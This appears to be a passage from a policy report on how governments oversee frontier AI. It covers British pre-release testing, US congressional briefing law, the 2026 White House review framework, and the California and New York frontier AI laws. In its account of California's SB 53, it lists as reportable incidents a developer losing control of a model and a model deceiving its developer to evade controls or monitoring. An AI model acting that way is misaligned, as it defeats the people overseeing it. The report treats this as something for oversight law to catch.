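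Bostrom asks critics to compare his model with realistic alternatives. Under a secret American project, for example, foreigners would get no votes, profits or annual report. This is a fair defence of the model as a way to spread money and some influence. The defence is weaker for a government that wants to know whether next month's AI system can break into its power grid.

### Britain's early access to American models

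Nobody has built either arrangement. The closest thing so far to a partner state's access is the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It tests advanced models, often before their release, and developers take part voluntarily.

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British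 official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had already not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. Its announcement added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's Greek-language *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not received the model in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month. He also pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

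There had been a similar limit earlier that year. The US Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

The American official's reason was that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. This is somewhat persuasive when a model is good at finding software flaws, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and also need time to repair it. The wait also ended only when an American review was complete, and Britain could neither predict when that would happen nor speed it up. The US testing body is also smaller than Britain's. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at $10 million a year, about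 an eighth of its British counterpart's.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Reuters report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the White House nor the two companies had yet responded to requests for comment. It does not mention whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1.

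Britain had to lobby because it had no right to invoke. Forethought's draft treaty would have given it, as a founder, a vote on deploying such a model but no right to test it first. A short clause could add that right by giving every founder's testers the model a fixed number of days before a vote and setting a fixed limit on any American head start.

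## Secret briefings to the US Congress on intelligence programmes

The intelligence committees of the US Congress have a legal right to learn about secret programmes, a right Britain lacks in its dealings with American AI companies. The committees' experience since 1980 gives a good deal of evidence about how useful such a right is.

### The duty to report

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They must report significant failures and significant planned activities in writing and explain why they are important. They must also hand over any material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity. These duties are limited by "due regard" for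 protecting sensitive sources and methods, and the agencies are the first to judge what they can withhold on those grounds.

Stricter rules apply to covert action, which is an attempt to influence conditions abroad without the American role becoming apparent. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, and it must name each agency that takes a significant part. The president normally has to report the finding in writing to both committees before the action starts. The committees also get a written report every quarter on each covert action under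 way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Look Back at Congressional Oversight of Intelligence, 2011-2012*.

The committees cannot veto a covert action. As the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains, members who object can complain to the president or try to cut off the action's funding. But the CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, so the action may be well under way before Congress can refuse to fund it.

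### The eight-leader rule

The president may report a finding to only eight people if he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests require it. The eight are the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and the two party leaders in each chamber. The group is much like the one that heard about the atomic bomb in 1944.

Congress created this rule in 1980 to get more information, after President Carter told neither committee in advance about his failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a president worried about leaks could inform a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The rule's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, but the law doesn't give them that power, and the Congressional Research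 Service found no sign of it in the committees' own rules. Members who took part told the Service that the executive branch had set the conditions.

A president can also give no advance notice. He must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1991 congressional negotiators said this meant within a few days. They were writing after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund Nicaraguan rebels. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet the deadline but might claim a constitutional right to wait longer.

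In 2009 the House committee tried to move the power to limit notice from the president to the committees. The White House warned of a veto, and Congress settled for milder changes, which became law in 2010. The president must now give the eight leaders his reasons in writing. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, describe it in general terms, and keep a record of who received the finding and when. Within 180 days he must either give all the committee members access to the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons. He can keep sending new statements, so the restriction can last for years. The law doesn't entitle the excluded members to see the reasons.

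### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept calls and internet messages that crossed the US border and involved suspected members of al-Qaeda or its affiliates. The agency also collected phone and email records in bulk. It did both without orders from the court that normally approves such surveillance.

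*Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) records who in Congress knew about the surveillance programme. The senator's own staff wrote it for the record, so it is sympathetic to him, but it gives dates and often cites documents. On 25 October 2001, officials briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The same day, the Senate voted 98 to 1 to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, which rewrote parts of surveillance law. Nearly all the senators who voted did not know that the president had already authorised surveillance outside that law.

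At a public hearing in October 2002, NSA director Michael Hayden asked members of the two committees to find out from their constituents where to draw the line between security and liberty. Thirteen of the fifteen senators and eighteen of the twenty representatives on the committees did not know about the programme.

Officials had briefed four committee leaders rather than the eight leaders in the eight-leader rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents often brief only these four, although neither statute nor committee rules seem to provide for it. The party leaders in Congress first heard about the programme on 10 March 2004, when the Justice Department was refusing to certify that part of it was legal.

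Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice-chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. After a briefing on 17 July, he wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney by hand about his concerns, but Cheney did not reply. Rockefeller wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the activities, much less endorse them. Before sending the letter, he spoke to the committee's senior Democratic staff member but could not tell him what the briefing had been about.

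Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had exposed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told reporters that he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned, as The Washington Times (2005) reported. Cheney later said that everyone in the briefings had agreed to the programme and nobody had objected, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*. Accounts also differ on when Rockefeller first heard of the programme. His staff said in 2005 that it was on the day of the letter, according to UPI (2005), but Adler and colleagues put his first briefing six months earlier.

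These disputes matter because officials treated the briefings as a form of consent. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden continued the programme in March 2004 despite the Justice Department's doubts partly because the members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported it. After the programme became public, the administration argued that it had Congress's full support.

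Some legislators think the people in those briefings had more power than they admit. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who once chaired the House committee, dismissed the claim that a briefed member can do nothing, and said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. That is a fair point about a member who is sure the policy is wrong, but Rockefeller didn't know enough to be sure.

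Publicity then led to the wider oversight that the briefings had not produced. By May 2006 every member of the Senate committee and three committee staff had some access to the programme, though the Democrats' lawyer did not. In January 2007 the administration announced that a court had approved orders covering the surveillance.

### CIA detention and interrogation

From 2002 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding and keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. The main account of what Congress knew is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). To prepare it, a small group of committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails, memoranda and interview transcripts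 between 2009 and 2012. The full study of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified, but the committee published its findings and a long summary in December 2014.

The CIA briefed Congress on its interrogation techniques only after it had begun using them. The Justice Department approved the techniques on 1 August 2002, and the CIA then used them on its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The agency briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee on 4 September and the leaders of the Senate committee on 27 September. It did not brief the Senate committee's other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. Bush himself may have known few details before that year. According to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed him on the specific techniques until April 2006, after the agency had used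 them on 38 of the 39 prisoners subjected to them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the briefings were also inaccurate. The CIA made the interrogations sound milder than they were and overstated what they produced. The committee checked 20 of the counterterrorism successes that the CIA most often credited to its interrogation techniques, and found every claim wrong in some fundamental way. In some cases, the success had no connection with anything the prisoners said. In others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or had got it from the prisoner before using the techniques. The agency regularly left out the other sources, so even an accurate statement about what a prisoner had revealed could mislead.

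John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2014, rejected the study's findings that the agency had misled Congress and its account of how the agency had briefed members (Roll Call, 2014). The same article quotes the committee's statement that an internal CIA review had found "numerous inaccuracies" in the agency's claims about effectiveness.

Members of the committee's Republican minority wrote that, overall, the CIA had tried to keep Congress informed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report*. They also complained that the study had cost over $40 million, by the CIA's estimate, and made no recommendations, although its terms of reference called for them. Susan Collins, a Republican, criticised the study's methods but concluded from it that some prisoners had been tortured.

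One weakness of the study is that its staff interviewed no CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not compel its employees to appear. They relied instead on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme. So the study is stronger on what the CIA wrote down than on what its officers believed or said in the briefings. But the most damaging evidence about the briefings comes from the CIA's own emails. Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman in 2002, asked repeatedly for more information. CIA staff discussed how to get "off the hook on the cheap", noted that he would soon leave the committee, and never answered him.

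### What makes a briefing useful

A legislator first needs help from someone who understands the subject. Rockefeller could not judge the surveillance programme because he had nobody to ask. The interrogation programme had a slightly wider audience because the CIA let staff directors, who are senior committee aides, attend some of its briefings. But the agency still controlled the facts they heard.

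Legislators' notes matter because without them the agency's record of a briefing is the only one. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some limited notifications as briefings with no written record or note-taking. In September 2002 someone at the House briefing questioned whether the techniques were legal. The CIA deleted this from its one-paragraph record, then used nearly the same text to describe the Senate briefing three weeks later.

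Rockefeller's notes proved useful when he could take them. In March 2005 he filled seven pages while Jose Rodriguez, the CIA's counterterrorism chief, briefed him. He asked about videotapes of interrogations, and the notes indicate that Rodriguez did not reveal that any existed. About six months later, Rodriguez ordered the tapes destroyed. Yet according to a CIA list, its officers had mentioned the tapes in February 2003 to Roberts and to Rockefeller's own staff director, though the staff director had since left that job and the only record of the briefing is the CIA's.

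Overseers with access to original records can check the summaries they are given. In February 2005 Porter Goss, then the CIA's director, testified that the agency had carried out about eight of its inspector general's ten recommendations on the treatment of prisoners. The inspector general's office counted five. Because of the discrepancy, the full committee gained access to the recommendations, but not to the rest of the report. Senator Carl Levin kept asking for a legal opinion on specific techniques without knowing that the committee's chairman and vice-chairman already had it. The CIA had attached it to the inspector general's report and forbidden them to share it.

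The committee's later study shows how much original records can add, but also how long it can take to get answers from them. The committee finished the study almost four years after President Obama ended the programme, and some records were still hard to find. The CIA had described Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding in emails but not in its official cables, and it could not produce all the emails the committee wanted.

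Informed legislators still need a way to act. The Senate committee's Democrats asked for a formal investigation in March 2005, but Cheney opposed it and the Republican majority did not agree. In February 2008 both chambers voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation techniques in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. The votes came about seventeen months after the full Senate committee first heard about the programme, which is some evidence that telling more members makes action more likely. It is weaker evidence that members would have stopped the programme if they had known about it in 2002, when many Americans wanted the CIA to do whatever it could to prevent another attack.

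### What AI governance writers propose

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on AI governance, warns that the covert-action law's eight-leader rule and vague "timely fashion" deadline could each leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. Congress could set a fixed deadline, abolish the 180-day exception, and extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees where a covert action plausibly amounts to a use of force. These changes are meant to signal American restraint by ensuring that Congress would examine a covert first strike before it happened. They would help inform Congress about one kind of plan for using AI, but would not give it regular reports on what an AGI project had built.

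*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a different kind of overseer, a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Special auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The board would have the expertise and power that Rockefeller lacked. It would still need access to the project's original records, because a misleading summary could lead it to approve a dangerous model.

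For an AGI project, the notification laws are mainly a precedent. They cover intelligence activities and covert actions, so they would probably not apply to a company or government laboratory training a model until somebody used the model for one of those purposes. Even then, officials might disagree about which rule applied. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dennis Blair, as nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention and interrogation programme was a covert action, so briefings on them should not have been limited to eight congressional leaders. The committee's own study, however, calls the interrogation programme a covert action.

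The timing would also need to change. A president can restrict access to a finding for 180 days before he has to justify the restriction again, whereas Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after opening the model to staff. A legislature that copied this system for AGI could shorten the 180-day period to a few weeks. It could also let each briefed member bring a cleared technical adviser and keep notes in the committee's safe. This would cost little, and only a few more people would know the secret.

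## The White House framework of 2026: confidential review under unpublished rules

In the summer of 2026 the White House set up a system for reviewing the most advanced American AI models before their release. Officials explained the rules to some of the companies whose models they wanted to review, but did not publish the rules. According to a lawsuit filed that September, Congress had not seen them either.

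### Testing by agreement

The review system grew out of testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons. The center opened in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed similar agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs to match the administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations by the Commerce Department's count, including some of unreleased models. The count does not show how many models worried the testers,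 or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The agreements were voluntary, and no law made the centre permanent. Its leadership was also insecure. In April the White House had pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. But the centre was a civilian agency and could share its findings with the public and other researchers.

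### The order of 2 June

By then the White House was already planning a larger measure, an executive order, and on 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on it, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). President Trump pulled the order that week because he thought it "could've been a blocker" to America's lead over China, ABC 17 News reported.

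He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders got access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies seem to have had some influence on the terms well before anyone else could comment on them.

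The order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified set of benchmarks and a voluntary framework for developers, which the order did not classify. The benchmarks would determine which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency would run them. Under the framework, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sets out, a developer would give access to a covered model in tiers, first to the government exclusively for up to 30 days, then to "trusted partners", and then to the general public.

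Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that licenses medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order rules this out, quoting a clause under which the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used other powers, giving Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. It first restored Mythos 5 only to trusted partners chosen by government agencies, which did not publish the partners' names or the reasons for choosing them. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted partners.

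That month officials also told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the instruction. The White House had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements too. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

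### What the companies heard in August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as telling reporters that the text being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that they had not yet seen the details, so the draft may have left a good deal out.

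On 4 August, officials briefed invited companies on the framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds Google, but quotes a source who recalled only a handful of companies in the room. Forlini describes the text as the current draft, so the version they saw may not have been final.

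Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly through reporters' unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

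The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This could help American companies that release such models, since they would avoid a month's delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Chinese developers would have been very unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

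Officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which limits what a review can achieve. A 30-day review ending when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have started nearly two weeks after its staff began using the model. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited" in their access to a model under review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the rule would be important because it would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. But the word could also refer to government employees.

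Nobody outside the framework knows who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government can be one. An ally might want to know, since Britain had trouble getting early access that autumn.

### 132 pages, mostly blank

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. On 7 August it wrote to the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the names of the companies taking part, but not for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the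 same order without naming any participating companies.

The law gives agencies ten days to decide whether to expedite a request. According to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the cyber director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Three weeks after the requests, no agency had produced anything, and on 1 September the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month.

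Their argument for speed applies to any reporting scheme for AI. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release means another decision under the unpublished rules. If the case took the usual time, the group might get the rules only after officials had applied them to several more models. Congress also faced a deadline, because the law protecting companies from liability for sharing information, on which GOLD EAGLE relied, was due to expire on 30 September. Legislators had to decide whether to renew it without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

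The science office then quickly released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reported on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had redacted nearly everything. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that she expected to agree a timetable for further releases very soon.

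### Secret results and secret rules

The White House kept the tests and their results confidential, along with the rules and the identity of the reviewers. The reasons for hiding the tests and results don't necessarily apply to the rules and reviewers. An examination board, for example, keeps its questions secret until the day of the exam and sends marks only to the candidate, but everyone can read the syllabus and find out who does the marking.

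| Information | Status | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of testing a model | Confidential, though the testing centre published some assessments until June | The reviewers |
| Benchmarks and threshold | Classified | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Text of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | The government and the companies it briefed |
| Names of trusted partners and how officials chose them | Unpublished | The government |

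There are good reasons to keep many test results confidential. Publishing them could help people misuse the model, and a company is more willing to hand over an unreleased product if its rivals won't read about it. Outsiders can still judge a confidential review if they know its rules, such as who tests the model, for how long, and what happens if it does badly. Without the rules, they can't tell whether a newly released model passed the review, fell below the threshold for review, or came from a developer that declined to take part.

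The White House gave no reasons for keeping the framework private when Semafor asked. A Semafor commentary suggests two. The first is that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what new models can do, which is worth hiding because it could help in both attacking and defending computer systems. The second is that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody fully understands these models and the rules are about as mature as air safety was in the 1920s.

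The first reason is a strong argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. A foreign intelligence service that saw them would learn which attacks the Americans were testing for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order already classifies both the benchmarks and the threshold. An attacker would learn very little from the length of the review or the terms on which companies take part. The list of trusted partners is a harder case, since spies might target the company with the weakest security, but officials could publish how they choose partners without naming them.

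The second reason is weaker. Governments often publish draft rules because they are unfinished and somebody may spot a mistake. Three companies had that chance here. The commentary concedes that regulators don't approve medicines by secret methods or test car safety in secret, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate the models.

Advocates of stricter regulation made much the same complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, said a rulebook for stopping companies from endangering the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is worse than either part alone, because a company that breaks a published voluntary commitment at least risks embarrassment, while nobody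 outside would notice if it broke one of these.

Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If so, secrecy could reduce the number of models the government sees, which would defeat the purpose of the framework. Smaller companies also feared that a few large ones were shaping rules that would suit themselves.

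Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He wants less regulation than Americans for Responsible Innovation does, yet both objected to the secrecy. The order forbids mandatory licensing, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would remember that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply in June. That episode came before the framework, so it doesn't show how officials have used it. Publishing the rules would help settle whether the arrangement amounts to licensing, because anyone could then read what happens to a company that declines.

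Protect Democracy adds that the officials who choose trusted partners could reward friends and punish critics. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used. Published criteria would not prevent favouritism, but an excluded company could cite them to challenge its exclusion.

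### The September accord

Trump signed a separate agreement at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026).

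The White House did publish this agreement, so outsiders can hold the companies to it. However, it covers only the companies' supervision of themselves, not the government's review of their models.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of advanced AI, had argued in August that the work belonged in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it. The laws on informing Congress about intelligence activities may not cover the force, even with an intelligence chief leading it.

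Task force members met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company was to form an internal team, hire its own external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it would stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

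### The testing centre and the White House

The order on names turned the Commerce Department's testing centre into the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre still tests models and has a part in the framework. In October the White House was planning to move in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Kratsios and Cairncross had already been helping to manage the centre for six months, at the commerce secretary's invitation.

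On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which La Nación carried, relies on two anonymous former officials, but it is consistent with the October account. By then the centre had no permanent director. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in.

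Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. It could equally influence them to hurt a company it disliked, as Burns's removal suggests. An informal arrangement makes either kind of interference harder to detect, because no document sets out who may change a report or overrule a tester.

Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needed. But its published assessments were its best protection against interference, because other researchers could compare them with their own results. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing while they implemented the order. They announced in August that the framework was complete, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, but the centre was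 still not publishing in November.

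## What frontier AI laws require in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report on their most capable models. Developers that break these laws risk a fine. The laws are public, whereas the White House has kept the rules of its own review private. Under all three laws, developers publish some information and give the rest to a regulator in confidence. The laws differ mostly in how much the regulator gets and how soon.

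### What California developers must publish

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

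The law covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover job losses, even if a model put thousands of people out of work.

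Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The developer must keep the promises in its framework, but a vague framework commits it to little.

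The second public document is a report that the developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

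Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited release counts as deployment, so Anthropic probably had to publish at least these summaries when it gave its Project Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they keep internal.

### What only the emergency office receives

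Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The law does not specify what the summaries should contain.

All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

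- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

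This list is narrow enough that stealing the weights of the world's best model would not trigger a report if nobody was hurt. A report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved.

The public can't get these documents through a records request, because the law exempts them. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know can see the reports on internal use. The office or the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the reports on internal use, so it is unclear whether the office can forward those too. From January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, but the information will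 be anonymised and aggregated, so legislators may not be able to tell whether several incidents happened at the same company.

### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

A developer may cut passages from its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

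A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to redact the document. The law gives the public, the press and legislators no procedure for challenging a redaction, and no office routinely receives the full text. The attorney general could probably sue over an unnecessary redaction on the grounds that the document did not comply with the law, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation, and the developer writes the published explanation of the redaction.

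The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. "Misleading" should cover half-truths, such as a summary that describes nine reassuring tests but omits a tenth, alarming one. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

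Employees are the most likely to know what a redacted passage contained. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem while training a model would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

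Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

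Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under this clause if it doesn't. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading companies it is a far smaller share.

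### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced most of the act's original text with text from California's law. It also narrowed the group of large developers by replacing a computing-power test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

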